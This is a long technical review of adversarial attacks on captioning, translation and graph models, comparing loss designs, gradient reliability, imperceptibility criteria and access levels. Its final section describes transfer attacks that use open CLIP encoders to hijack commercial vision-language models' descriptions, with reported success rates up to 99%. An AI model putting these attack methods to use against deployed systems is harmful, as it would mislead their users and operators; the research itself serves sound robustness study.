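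Classifiers, detectors and captioning systems all take pixels as input, so an attacker can use the same small steps on all of them and only needs to change the loss. Captioning and translation systems both produce sentences, so the same loss can work for both, but the translation attack needs a different way to turn the altered input back into a valid one.

### The same keyword loss for captions and translations

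The keyword losses of Show-and-Fool and Seq2Sick differ only in the gate that stops two keywords from competing for one position. In Show-and-Fool, a keyword that is already the top-scoring word at a position blocks only the other keywords there, while in Seq2Sick it also blocks itself. Taken literally, the Seq2Sick formula would make the search look for a second position for "Hund" as soon as "Hund" had the top score at its first. Cheng and colleagues explain that only the remaining keywords need another position, so the formula is probably a mistake.

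The two papers share four of their five authors, so the match doesn't show that separate groups arrived at the same loss. The match is still useful because the two attacks have almost the same goal but very different inputs.

### Three ways to change whole words and links

When an input consists of discrete units, an attacker can rank single edits by their gradients, take small steps and project the result back to a valid input, or search over probabilities and sample from them. Suppose each word's embedding is a single number x, and the attacker wants to raise the loss x − 0.6x². The current word is at 0, and the possible replacements are at 1 and 3. The word at 1 is the best choice because its loss is 0.4, compared with 0 for the current word and −2.4 for the word at 3.

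The slope at the current word is 1, so the predicted gains in loss used for ranking are 1 for the word at 1 and 3 for the word at 3. The attacker picks the word at 3, but the loss falls by 2.4. Running the model on both candidates before choosing would have prevented the mistake.

With projection, the attacker moves along the slope in steps of, say, 0.2. If the attacker returns to the nearest real word after each step, the search goes back to 0 every time. If the steps add up first, the search reaches the top of the curve at about 0.83, where the nearest real word is at 1.

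A search over probabilities feeds the model a weighted average of the embeddings. It might put 72% on the current word and 28% on the word at 3, which gives an average of 0.84, close to the top of the curve. But no word has that embedding, so a sample will be either the current word or the word at 3, which is the worst one. Gumbel-Softmax reduces this problem in the relaxed-distribution attack.

Ranking works in nearly the same way for text and graphs. In a thesis that covers both, Ebrahimi (2018), in *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, scores the replacement of a link between nodes i and j with one between i and k as

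∂J/∂A(i,k) − ∂J/∂A(i,j)

multiplied by a constant that depends on the number of neighbours of node i. This is the flip score for letters, with links in place of characters.

The attacks differ more in how they use projection. Seq2Sick and TransFool project onto real words while they search. The PGD attack on graphs projects only onto the budget, so links keep fractional strengths until the attack samples whole links at the end. It therefore combines projection with a search over probabilities. Sampling of this kind in text attacks dates back to at least 2018, when a paper that Cheng and colleagues cite used a Gumbel method on text classifiers.

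The methods also have different drawbacks. Ranking always produces a real input but scores each edit as if it were the only one. Projection can change several words together, but Cheng and colleagues found that looking up the nearest real word was the slowest part of Seq2Sick. A search over probabilities needs a number for every option. For a sentence of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 1.5 million numbers, which are easy to store, unlike the billions that a large graph needs.

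### How far can an attacker trust the gradient?

In the toy example, ranking failed because the slope at one word was a poor guide to the effect of replacing the whole word. Real flip scores seem to do better, since Ebrahimi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 between estimated and true increases in loss. But their test compared totals for whole sentences, with one flip in every word, so the correlation measures how well the scores rank sentences, not competing edits within one sentence. Longer sentences get more flips, which could raise both totals and inflate the correlation, while using only the best-scoring flips could lower it. The estimates also varied less than the true increases, so they predict order better than size.

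Gradients for links have similar problems. Ebrahimi found that an attack that only followed the largest gradients could keep editing one node without raising the total loss. This could happen at sensitive nodes with few neighbours, where any new link has a large gradient. The remedy was to edit the link with the largest gradient, exclude the nodes around it, repeat this with the remaining links, and recompute the gradients once the edits had covered the graph.

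Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, traced part of the error to the jump in a link's value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). If the slope of the loss falls steadily from 1 to 0 over that jump, the usual estimate uses only the first slope and predicts a rise of 1, but the true rise is 0.5. Their method averages the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which gives 0.4 here. They do this only for the 64 links with the most promising ordinary gradients, because doing it for every pair of nodes would take too long.

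Poisoning attacks have a further source of error, because they compute gradients on a surrogate model whose trained weights depend on its random starting weights. Liu and colleagues trained a surrogate 500 times from different random weights and compared the gradients for two links. The gradient averaged about 0.007 for one link and 0.004 for the other, and attacking the link with the higher average did more damage. But the gradients varied so much between runs that a single run could rank the two links in the wrong order. A white-box evasion attacker doesn't have this problem, because the model's weights are known and fixed.

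Correcting these errors helped a little. With 5% of the links changed, the new attack did more damage than older ones in seven of eight tests. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points more than the best version of Metattack. Removing the five-point estimate and its shortlist weakened the attack by less than one percentage point on average. The ordinary gradient is therefore inaccurate but can still be used to find many of the harmful links. This agrees with the earlier result that GradArgmax came close to the most damaging single deletion on citation networks.

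Errors in the gradient matter less if the attacker uses it only to shortlist candidates and then computes the true loss for each. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tested a version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack on language models, using gradients predicted from one of the model's hidden layers. The attack still used the true loss to choose which token replacement to keep, and its success rates were similar to those with exact gradients. Ebrahimi and colleagues likewise found that their beam search worked better when it used the true loss after the changes made so far instead of a sum of estimates.

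Another option is to consider only small moves. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models handle wrongly, limits each search to tokens near the current one, where the estimates are more accurate. In the toy example, this would have ruled out the word at 3, but it could also rule out a distant word that really is the best choice.

### Are sequence models more robust than image classifiers?

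Cheng and colleagues concluded that models which turn one sequence into another are inherently more robust than image classifiers because they take discrete input and have an almost unlimited number of possible outputs. They noted that a targeted attack on an image classifier almost always succeeds with an invisible change, whereas turning a whole translation into a particular sentence is harder, and readers can notice even one changed word.

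The number of possible outputs is the weaker of the two explanations for why translation is harder to attack, because captioning systems also have an almost unlimited number. Show-and-Fool still produced a chosen caption for 95.8% of photographs. When the target was three keywords, the two attacks used almost the same loss, but Show-and-Fool succeeded on 96.0% of photographs, while Seq2Sick succeeded on 69.6% of translations and had to change nearly half the words. The models and data were different, so the input may not explain the whole gap, but the number of possible outputs can't be the main cause.

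A long output makes it easier to cause some error but harder to force one exact sentence. Suppose an edit has a 5% chance of changing each of 20 output words, independently of the others. At least one word will then change with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If an attacker could instead force each word they chose with 95% probability, all 20 would be right only 36% of the time. Cheng and colleagues didn't report attacks that accept any change to the output, because Seq2Sick could easily succeed on 100% of inputs and they considered the task trivial.

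Some sentences are impossible for a model to generate, so an attacker who wants one of them will fail, whatever the budget. But this protects the user only from those sentences, and an attacker can usually choose another.

Ebrahimi's thesis ranked the tasks differently. It rated translation systems as highly sensitive to white-box, black-box and random changes, graph models as highly sensitive to white-box and black-box changes, and text classifiers as highly sensitive only to white-box changes. The text classifier and the translator used the same encoder design and took letters as input, so comparing them holds more constant than comparing a translator with an image classifier. The result contradicts the idea that a larger set of outputs makes a model more robust. But the ratings are only "high" or "low", and a wrong label is a different kind of failure from a lower BLEU score.

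The argument that discrete input makes a task harder to attack conflates three possibilities: the attack may be harder to optimise, its changes may be easier to notice, or the model itself may be more stable.

Seq2Sick shows that an attack can fail because its search misses harmful inputs that do exist. The simple version, without projection during the search, failed on all 100 news texts. The full method got one keyword into 99.8% of the summaries of texts from the same collection, changing an average of 2 words out of 30.

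How easily people notice a change depends on the input and the reader, and it doesn't measure how strongly the model responds. People can see a replaced word even when it doesn't affect the model's output, and they may miss a pixel change that does. In practice, visibility limits which changes an attacker can make unnoticed.

A model is stable on an input if no permitted change produces the wrong output. This is easier to check when inputs are discrete, although that doesn't make the model more stable. Checking every single-letter replacement in a sentence of 80 characters takes only a few thousand runs of the translator. If none of them breaks the translation, the model is certain to be stable for that sentence and that budget. Dai and colleagues tested graphs exhaustively in the same way, by trying every permitted deletion. An image with 268,203 values, each of which may stay the same or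 move one brightness level up or down, has up to 3 to the power of 268,203 versions, which is too many to test.

Discrete units inside the model don't guarantee stability either. Some newer systems first turn an image into a short list of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but tiny changes to the image can still alter those tokens. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) attacked tokenizers that represent each image with 128 tokens, changing no pixel value by more than 2 or 4 brightness levels out of 255. On 500 ImageNet photographs, most of the tokens changed even when the attack failed to mislead the model that used them.

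### What a fair comparison would need

In their review of the field, Xu and colleagues define a classifier's robustness as the size of the smallest change that causes an error, averaged over all inputs. This definition works well for comparing two classifiers on the same photographs. It can't rank a captioning system against a translator, because the change is measured as a distance between pixel values for one and a number of words for the other, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. Comparing the two would require a common measure of the change, such as how often people notice it. The searches for the smallest change would also have to be equally good, because a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

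The attacks' goals also need to match, because requiring every word of a translation to change is much stricter than requiring one wrong label. For targeted attacks, the choice of target can matter more than the task, as it did when Ebrahimi and colleagues tried less likely target words. A fair test would choose targets with similar ranks or probabilities in each model's predictions.

Random changes of the same size are a useful baseline. When Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters in each word of German sentences, the translations had a BLEU score of 4.94 with swaps chosen by the gradient and 4.74 with random ones, so the gradient did no better than chance. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a stricter control in tests on language models. Its attack uses the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens at each chosen position. For every replacement the attack accepts,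 a random token also goes in the same position of a control text. Both texts have edits in the same places, so any extra damage comes from the choice of tokens.

Even a well-matched test would apply only to the models tested. Cheng and colleagues used the same kind of network for translation and summarization. Seq2Sick got three keywords into 69.6% of translations but 37% to 43% of summaries, depending on the news dataset. It also changed more words in the news texts, about nine on average compared with five in the sentences to be translated, although those sentences were shorter and it changed a larger share of their words.

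## When is a change small enough to count?

An attack exposes an error only if the altered input has the same correct answer as the original. If an attacker changes "dog" to "cat" in an English sentence and the German translation changes from "Hund" to "Katze", the new translation is correct. Checking whether the correct answer has changed would require a person or a perfect model to judge every altered input. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as a cap on pixel changes, a count of edited words or a statistical test on a graph.

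### What pixel norms miss

An ℓ∞ cap sets the same limit on the change to every pixel, but people don't see every pixel equally well. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, noticed that a small change can look larger in a dark part of a picture. Norms also don't depend on how the changes are arranged. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can alter thousands of values without changing its content, while a few dark pixels that close the gaps in a handwritten 3 can turn it into an 8.

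Researchers usually assume that changes within a small budget leave the class the same. Elsayed and colleagues tested how such changes affect people. Because they could not compute gradients through a human brain, they computed the changes on ten image classifiers and hoped they would also affect people. They gave each classifier a first layer that blurred the edges of the picture, as the human eye does. The budget was 32 brightness levels out of 255, large enough to see on a screen.

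Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 participants each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns, and then asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, they turned some of the perturbations upside down before adding them to the pictures. Flipping a perturbation kept its size and texture but removed almost all of its effect on classifiers. Among the people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 of 35 were less accurate with the unflipped perturbations than with the flipped ones. The same was true of 23 of the 32 who sorted broccoli from cabbage, and 16 of the 24 who sorted spiders from snakes.

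In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might be shown an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and asked whether it was a cat or a dog. They chose the class the attacker had targeted more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to recognise.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had fooled hurried people without changing the true class, because the altered pictures generally did not fool anyone who had time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later repeated the cat and dog task with no time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. People made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls, which makes the earlier conclusion less certain for a budget of 32. The changes may have hidden details that people needed to tell the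 animals apart.

Veerabadran and colleagues then used budgets of 2 to 16 levels, closer to those in ordinary attacks. They showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. One version might be changed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some rounds people had to pick the picture that looked more like a cat, and in others the one more like a truck. Someone who just preferred the cleaner picture would have chosen the same one both times.

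With a budget of 2 levels, people chose the version that the attack predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that was not used to compute the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the budget, but even at 16 levels they made relatively few mistakes when asked to name what was in a picture. The usual assumption therefore seems safe for budgets such as 4 or 8 levels, although the changes can have some effect on people.

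Forced choices can also exaggerate how far people and machines agree. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that people could predict the labels machines gave to many kinds of strange images, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and partly came from educated guesses based on features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. This objection applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' paired photographs, because both versions show the same scene.

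### Meaning kept in the source and lost in the translation

In text, a single edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an attack on a translator should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. Let x be the source sentence, x′ the altered one, y the correct translation of x, and y₀ and y′ the system's translations before and after the attack. If s measures the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 1, the loss in the translation is

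d = max( 0, [s(y, y₀) − s(y, y′)] / s(y, y₀) )

and the attack succeeds if

s(x, x′) + d > 1

This means the translation has lost a larger share of its meaning than the source has. Suppose the translation's similarity to the correct one falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so d is 0.5. If the altered source has a similarity of 0.8 to the original, the sum is 1.3 and the attack succeeds. If the attacker changed the source so much that its similarity to the original is only 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and the attack fails, although it did the same damage to the translation.

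The result depends on how s is measured. Michel and colleagues treat human judgement as the standard and score pairs of sentences from 0 to 5. A pair gets 0 if the meanings are completely different or one sentence is meaningless, 3 if the key information is the same but the details differ, and 5 if the meanings are essentially equal and both sentences are well formed. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided if they disagreed.

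Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Michel and colleagues also looked for an automatic score that agrees with them. They compared BLEU, METEOR (which recognises synonyms and word stems) and chrF, which counts the short runs of characters that two sentences share. These are the correlations with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Sentences | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
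| 900 pairs of French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| 1,200 pairs of English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

BLEU treats a misspelled word as a different word, while chrF still counts the letters that match. This helps chrF in French, where a third of the altered sentences contained swapped letters. In English, chrF's lead over METEOR was not statistically significant.

Michel and colleagues then used chrF to compare three versions of an attack that replaces three words per sentence, choosing them by flip score. The first version could use any word in the vocabulary, the second only the ten words with the closest embeddings, and the third only misspellings of the original word. The table shows the results for a word-based LSTM that translates French into English, on a scale where the threshold for success is 100. The examples are replacements for "Pourquoi" ("why"):

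| Permitted replacement | Example | Source similarity | Loss in translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | construisant ("building") | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 |
| Ten closest words | interrogez ("interrogate") | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 |
| Misspelling | Puorquoi | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 |

Only the misspellings consistently passed the threshold across the languages and models. An attack that could use any words damaged the translation slightly more, but it also damaged the source more.

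These sums are only as reliable as chrF, which favours misspellings and had a correlation of only 0.38 with the human ratings for sentences with swapped letters. The source score also barely falls when "Nacht" (night) becomes "nackt" (naked), a change of meaning that a person who knows German would notice at once. The sum could therefore pass the threshold even though the translator made no mistake.

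Seq2Sick's attack on "A child is splashing in the water" clearly fails this criterion. Cheng and colleagues list the altered version as "A children is unionists in the water", which is ungrammatical and makes no sense, so it would probably get 0 on the human scale. The German translation changed from "Ein Kind im Wasser" ("a child in the water") to "Kinder sind in der Wasser", followed by a marker for an unknown word. Apart from the marker and a wrong article, this says that children are in the water, which is about as much sense as anyone could make of the altered English. The source lost more of its meaning than the translation did, so the example does not show a serious translation error.

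To defend their altered sentences, Cheng and colleagues ran 500 altered news texts, inputs to their summariser, through an online service that rates sentiment. The rating changed for only 11 texts (2.2%), and they took this as proof that almost all the texts had kept their "semantic classification". But two texts can have the same sentiment and entirely different meanings, as "The bridge collapsed" and "The bank was robbed" do. In one of their own examples, "north korea is entering its fourth winter" of food shortages became "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". Both versions probably sound negative, because the rest of the sentence describes malnourished people at risk of dying.

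The sentiment check also provides little evidence about translation. The news texts averaged about 35 words, so changing two or three left most of each text intact. The translation sentences were only about a third as long, and Cheng and colleagues reported no sentiment check for them.

They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. On the same collection of news texts, it rose from 102 to 114 when the attack aimed for a completely different summary, to 160 when it targeted one keyword, and to 352 when it targeted two. They concluded that the altered texts kept their syntactic structure, but perplexity more than tripled in the two-keyword attack, which suggests that many of those texts no longer read like normal English.

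### Nettack's test for suspicious graphs

People can look at a photograph or read a sentence to judge a change, but nobody can spot a few false links in a graph with thousands of nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* therefore limits the number of changes its attack, Nettack, can make and also uses statistical tests to check them.

The main test concerns the number of links per node, called its degree. In many real graphs, most nodes have few links and a few have very many, and the share of nodes with k links falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α). Nettack estimates the exponent α for the original graph, for the altered graph and for both sets of degrees pooled together. If ℓ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the fitted curve matches the data, the test statistic is

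Λ = 2 · [ ℓ(original) + ℓ(altered) − ℓ(pooled) ]

A large Λ means two separate curves fit much better than a single one, so the graphs probably differ. Statisticians usually conclude this only when Λ exceeds about 3.84. Nettack accepts a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004, a limit so strict that two samples from the same distribution would fail it 95% of the time. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann chose this limit because they assumed that someone looking for tampering would rather investigate many false alarms than miss a real attack.

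A second test covers the words that an attacker adds to a paper. It calculates the chance of reaching the new word by picking one of the paper's existing words at random, then picking at random one of the words that have appeared with it anywhere in the collection. The new word passes if this chance is more than half the highest possible value. Suppose a paper contains only "Bayesian", which has appeared with 10 other words, and "the", which has appeared with 1,000. The highest possible chance is (1/10 + 1/1,000)/2, or 0.0505, so a new word needs more than 0.02525. A word that has appeared only with "Bayesian" passes with 0.05, while one that has appeared only with "the" fails with 0.0005.

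These tests make tampering harder to notice, but they don't establish that the right label has stayed the same. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker could rewire an entire graph without changing any node's degree. The attacker would replace the links A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B, and repeat this with other pairs. The degree distribution would stay the same, so Λ would not reveal the change, even if every paper cited papers on the wrong topics.

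### When a model should change its answer

To find out how often permitted changes alter the right answer, Gosch and colleagues built artificial graphs for which they could calculate the best possible classifier. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of being linked if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were not, which gives about as many same-class and different-class links per node as in Cora. Each node also had features, whose averages differed between the classes.

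A link is therefore 4.2 times as likely between nodes of the same class as between nodes of different classes. Suppose a node's features give no evidence about its class, and it has three links to class A and one to class B. Ignoring the slight evidence from missing links, the odds in favour of A are 4.2³/4.2, or about 18 to 1. If an attacker adds three links to nodes in class B, the odds become 4.2³/4.2⁴, or about 4 to 1 in favour of B. The best possible classifier would now predict B, so a model that also predicts B has not been fooled in any useful sense.

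Gosch and colleagues connected each test node to a number of nodes from the other class and counted how often the most likely class changed. The first column of the table shows how accurate the best classifier would be if it saw only the features. The others show the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed:

| Accuracy from features alone | 1 added link | 3 added links | Nettack's budget |
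|---|---|---|---|
| 68.4 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 99.4 |
| 83.4 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 80.5 |
| 92.6 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 51.7 |
| 99.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 9.1 |

Nettack's budget (two more changes than the node has links) was enough to change the most likely class of nearly every node when the features were weak. The most likely class changed much less often with small budgets, or in graphs where the features nearly determined the class.

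Gosch and colleagues describe these as changes to the true class, although a false citation changes the evidence about a paper's subject rather than the subject itself. With that evidence, even the best classifier would get the paper wrong. Such an attack can still do harm, because the system's owner ends up with a wrong label, but it does not reveal a flaw that a better model could avoid with the same information.

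This also means that a model can be too stable. Let f be the model, g the best possible classifier, G the original graph and G′ the altered one. For a given node, Gosch and colleagues define two kinds of failure:

adversarial example: f(G) = g(G), g(G′) = g(G), f(G′) ≠ g(G)

over-robust example: f(G) = g(G), g(G′) ≠ g(G), f(G′) = g(G)

A model wrongly changes its answer on an adversarial example and wrongly keeps it on an over-robust example. An ordinary robustness test counts only changed answers, so a model that assigns every node to the same class gets a perfect score.

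All the graph neural networks in the study were over-robust, meaning they kept some answers that should have changed. For one set of graphs with weak features, Gosch and colleagues allowed as many changes as a node had links and used a deliberately weak attack, which connected each node to the most similar nodes of the other class. Such unchanged answers made up 30.3% of a GCN's robustness as measured by an ordinary test. The share was 11.4% under Nettack, which finds more genuine errors before the right answer changes. Under the weak attack, combining the GCN with label propagation, a method that spreads known labels along the links, lowered the share to 20.9%.

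The researchers could not measure over-robustness directly on real citation graphs, because nobody knows the best possible classifier for them. On Cora-ML, the typical paper with a single link kept its predicted label even after the weak attack added more than ten links to papers in another class. The researchers suspect, but have not confirmed, that many of the most stable predictions are over-robust.

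The finding does not invalidate the earlier attack results, because the same budgets also allow many genuine adversarial examples. Strong attacks generally ranked the models in the same order whether or not the test accounted for changes in the right answer. With weak attacks, the ranking could change considerably. Success rates under large budgets should still be read with caution, because some answers counted as errors may be reasonable for the altered graph. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem in their test on graphs where a program could count the separate pieces.

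Image models can have the same fault. If a few added pixels turn a 3 into an 8 and the classifier still outputs "3", this counts as robustness in an ordinary test. In 2020 work cited by Gosch and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues called such cases invariance-based adversarial examples and asked people to judge the altered images. The risk is smaller with a budget of 4 or 8 brightness levels on a photograph, because people still recognise the original object. On a graph, two or three new links can outweigh all of a node's original links, and nobody can check the result by eye.

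There seems to be little work from 2025 or 2026 that measures whether the right answer stays the same after an input is altered. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes close by scoring each added link. The score is the dissimilarity of the two nodes multiplied by the weight the new link would have in a GCN, 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), where d is a node's number of links plus one. If the target has three links after the addition, this weight is 0.25 for a new neighbour that also has three and 0.1 for one that has 24. The score estimates how strongly a false link pushes the target towards a wrong label, and Fang and colleagues assume that the original label stays correct. But links to dissimilar nodes can also be good evidence for another class, so a high score doesn't show whether a link fools the model or should change its answer.

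## What does access to the internals add?

An attacker without the weights can change the input at random, query the model and observe its answers, or compute an attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. Comparing these methods with a gradient attack on the same model shows how much access to the weights helps the attacker.

### Breaking a translation and removing one word

Ebrahimi and colleagues made this comparison on their character-level translators. In one test, both attackers replaced a letter in every word, one by flip score and the other at random. In a harder test, they had to make a chosen word disappear from the translation. The table gives the BLEU score after the replacements, where lower means more damage, and the average number of edits in successful removals:

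| Source language | BLEU, gradient | BLEU, random | Edits per removal, gradient | Edits per removal, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4.27 | 6.98 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| German | 4.50 | 6.87 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Czech | 4.31 | 6.09 | 1.5 | 5.3 |

With its usual decoder, the French system scored 37.5 on unaltered text. Both attackers therefore wrecked its translations, and using the gradient lowered the score by less than three further points. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that random replacement does badly because it has to pick a letter from the whole alphabet, while random deletion only has to pick a place. This can't be the full explanation, because random insertion also picks from the whole alphabet, yet in French it did almost as well as chosen insertion (4.85 against 4.74).

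The gradient helped much more when the attacker wanted to remove one word. The random attacker needed three to four times as many edits. In French, the removals took 2,300 queries with the gradient and 8,900 without it. These are probably totals for the test set of about 1,100 sentences, since that would be about 2 and 8 queries per sentence, close to the number of edits. The running times were similar because the gradient attacker also has to compute and sort the derivatives.

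This suggests that knowledge of the model matters most when harmful changes are rare, as they can be when the attacker has a specific goal. If half of all edits damage a translation somehow, an attacker who edits at random needs two tries on average to damage it, but fifty to remove a particular word if only one edit in fifty does that. Harmful changes can also be rare when the goal is broad. Random noise hardly affected the early digit classifiers, although any wrong label would have counted as a success.

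Random editing is also the weakest black-box attack. An attacker who tried several edits and kept the one that most lowered the word's probability would probably need fewer than 7.7 edits.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

A better black-box attacker uses the answers to choose the next query. Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, studied an attacker who changes the links of one node and sees only the model's confidence scores. Let s hold a number for each possible change to those links, and let L be the margin by which the correct class leads. The attacker picks a random direction u of length 1, takes a small step δ along it, and makes one query. The estimate of the gradient is

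(N/δ) · L(s + δu) · u

where N is the number of nodes. A single estimate is very noisy, but errors tend to cancel out over many directions. An older method that tests each possible link separately needs two queries per node for every step, or 5,416 on Cora.

The attack succeeded on more than 80% of target nodes in three citation graphs, using 50 queries and a handful of changed links. Wang and colleagues did not run a white-box attack on the same nodes, so the result doesn't show how much access to the weights would have helped. A handful of links is also a large change in these graphs, where papers have fewer than five links on average.

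Full access doesn't guarantee a better attack either, as Dai and colleagues found when their genetic algorithm beat their gradient method on whole graphs.

### Captions on a second model

An attacker with a surrogate can compute exact gradients for the surrogate, but not for the model under attack. Chen and colleagues altered photographs to fool Show-and-Tell, then gave the successful ones to Show-Attend-and-Tell. They didn't expect the same caption from both, because the two models caption even unaltered photographs differently. In one example, the target caption was "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and Show-Attend-and-Tell captioned an altered photograph of a bathroom "A man on a surfboard in the air."

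The two models' captions for unaltered photographs had a BLEU score of 0.352 against each other, counting runs of up to four words. In the strongest setting of the attack, the second model's captions scored 0.245 against the target. Chen and colleagues call these figures close and conclude that most of the shortfall comes from the difference between the models, not from a failure of the attack to transfer.

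The figure of 0.352 is a sensible ceiling, because the second model would score roughly that if it saw the photograph the target caption came from. Unrelated captions also share some words, so the floor is above zero. The second model's captions before and after the attack scored 0.066 against each other, which gives a rough floor. The attack covered about 63% of the distance from floor to ceiling, and the same calculation with single-word BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR gives 63% to 65%. "Close" is therefore too generous a description, because the altered photographs transferred but lost more than a third of their effect.

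Transfer also required much larger changes, with an average ℓ2 norm of 21.8, about ten times that of the white-box attack. Spread evenly, this is about five brightness levels per pixel value instead of half a level. A smaller margin in the loss gave almost the same result (0.240) with changes half as large. The two models were also similar, with the same encoder design and training photographs, although fine-tuning had given the encoders different weights.

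Transfer between detectors was much weaker. The changes that Xie and colleagues computed on one version of Faster R-CNN hardly affected a version with a different underlying network.

### Knowing the encoder but not the decoder

Many captioning systems use a publicly available image encoder, so an attacker may have that part of the system and nothing else. Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested this grey-box case. The attacker picks a second photograph that shows the desired content and computes the features that the encoder would pass to the decoder. A separate network then learns a perturbation δ that gives the first photograph x similar features, by reducing

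‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x_target)‖₂²

where φ is the encoder up to the layer that the decoder reads. If this distance were zero, the decoder would receive the same input for both photographs and write the same caption, whatever its weights.

With the largest budget, the altered photographs produced exactly the target photograph's caption in 64.1% of cases on Show-and-Tell and 66.7% on Show-Attend-and-Tell. With the smallest budget, the rates were 31.9% and 39.3%. The paper's comparison with Show-and-Fool gives 66.7% for Show-and-Tell, but its detailed results list that figure for Show-Attend-and-Tell.

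These rates lie between two earlier results for Show-and-Tell. Chen and colleagues succeeded on 95.8% of photographs when they used gradients through the whole system, but on at most 34.5% when they attacked only the encoder's class labels, even with a looser test of success. Access to the decoder helps, but the label attacks did poorly largely because they targeted the wrong layer. The tests used different photographs and targets, so the comparison is only a rough measure of what each kind of access adds. The grey-box attack also needed larger changes, with an average ℓ2 norm of 6.6 on Show-and-Tell, compared with 2.2 for the white-box attack.

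### Surrogates for translators and graph models

The relaxed-distribution attack on translators lost almost nothing in transfer. Sadrizadeh and colleagues computed the token probabilities on Marian, drew 100 sentences from them, and kept the one that mBART50 translated worst. The table compares this with the same attack using mBART50's own gradients. WSLS is an attack that replaces words and relies on many queries to the target:

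| Attack on mBART50 | Success, French | Tokens changed | Success, German | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own gradients | 65.2% | 8.9% | 66.5% | 9.5% |
| Marian's gradients, 100 queries | 66.3% | 14.7% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| WSLS, over 1,200 queries | 55.9% | 31.1% | 47.3% | 29.1% |

The surrogate attack succeeded about as often as the white-box one but changed more of the sentence. The attacker used the target's answers to choose among the 100 sentences, so this wasn't a pure transfer attack. The goal was also vague. Part of a fall in BLEU comes from correct translations of the altered words, and that part would appear with any translator. These results don't show whether a surrogate would work as well for removing or inserting a particular word.

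Attacks on graphs also transfer well from a simplified surrogate. After Nettack's direct attacks, ordinary GCNs classified at most 6% of the target nodes correctly, so access to the real weights could have added little. But the linear surrogate combined neighbours the same way as the GCNs and learned from the same graph, and the attack had a generous perturbation budget.

### From open encoders to commercial vision-language models

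Outsiders attack commercial vision-language models by using open image encoders such as CLIP as surrogates. The usual approach resembles the grey-box captioning attack. The attacker changes one photograph until several encoders give it features similar to those of a target photograph, then sends the changed photograph to the commercial model and asks for a description.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claimed more than 90% success with this approach against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. It also reported that models that reason before answering were no more robust than their ordinary counterparts, perhaps because they reason in text and use similar vision components.

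Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, improved the method and tested it on newer models. They found that gradients from two overlapping crops of the same picture were nearly unrelated, so they averaged over ten crops at each step. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which another AI model judged that the description matched the target, with a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255:

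| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack, one CLIP encoder | 0–2 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| 2025 attack, several encoders | 40 | 40 | 85 |
| Improved attack, CLIP encoders only | 60 | 61 | 97 |
| Improved attack, two more kinds of model | 73 | 75 | 99 |

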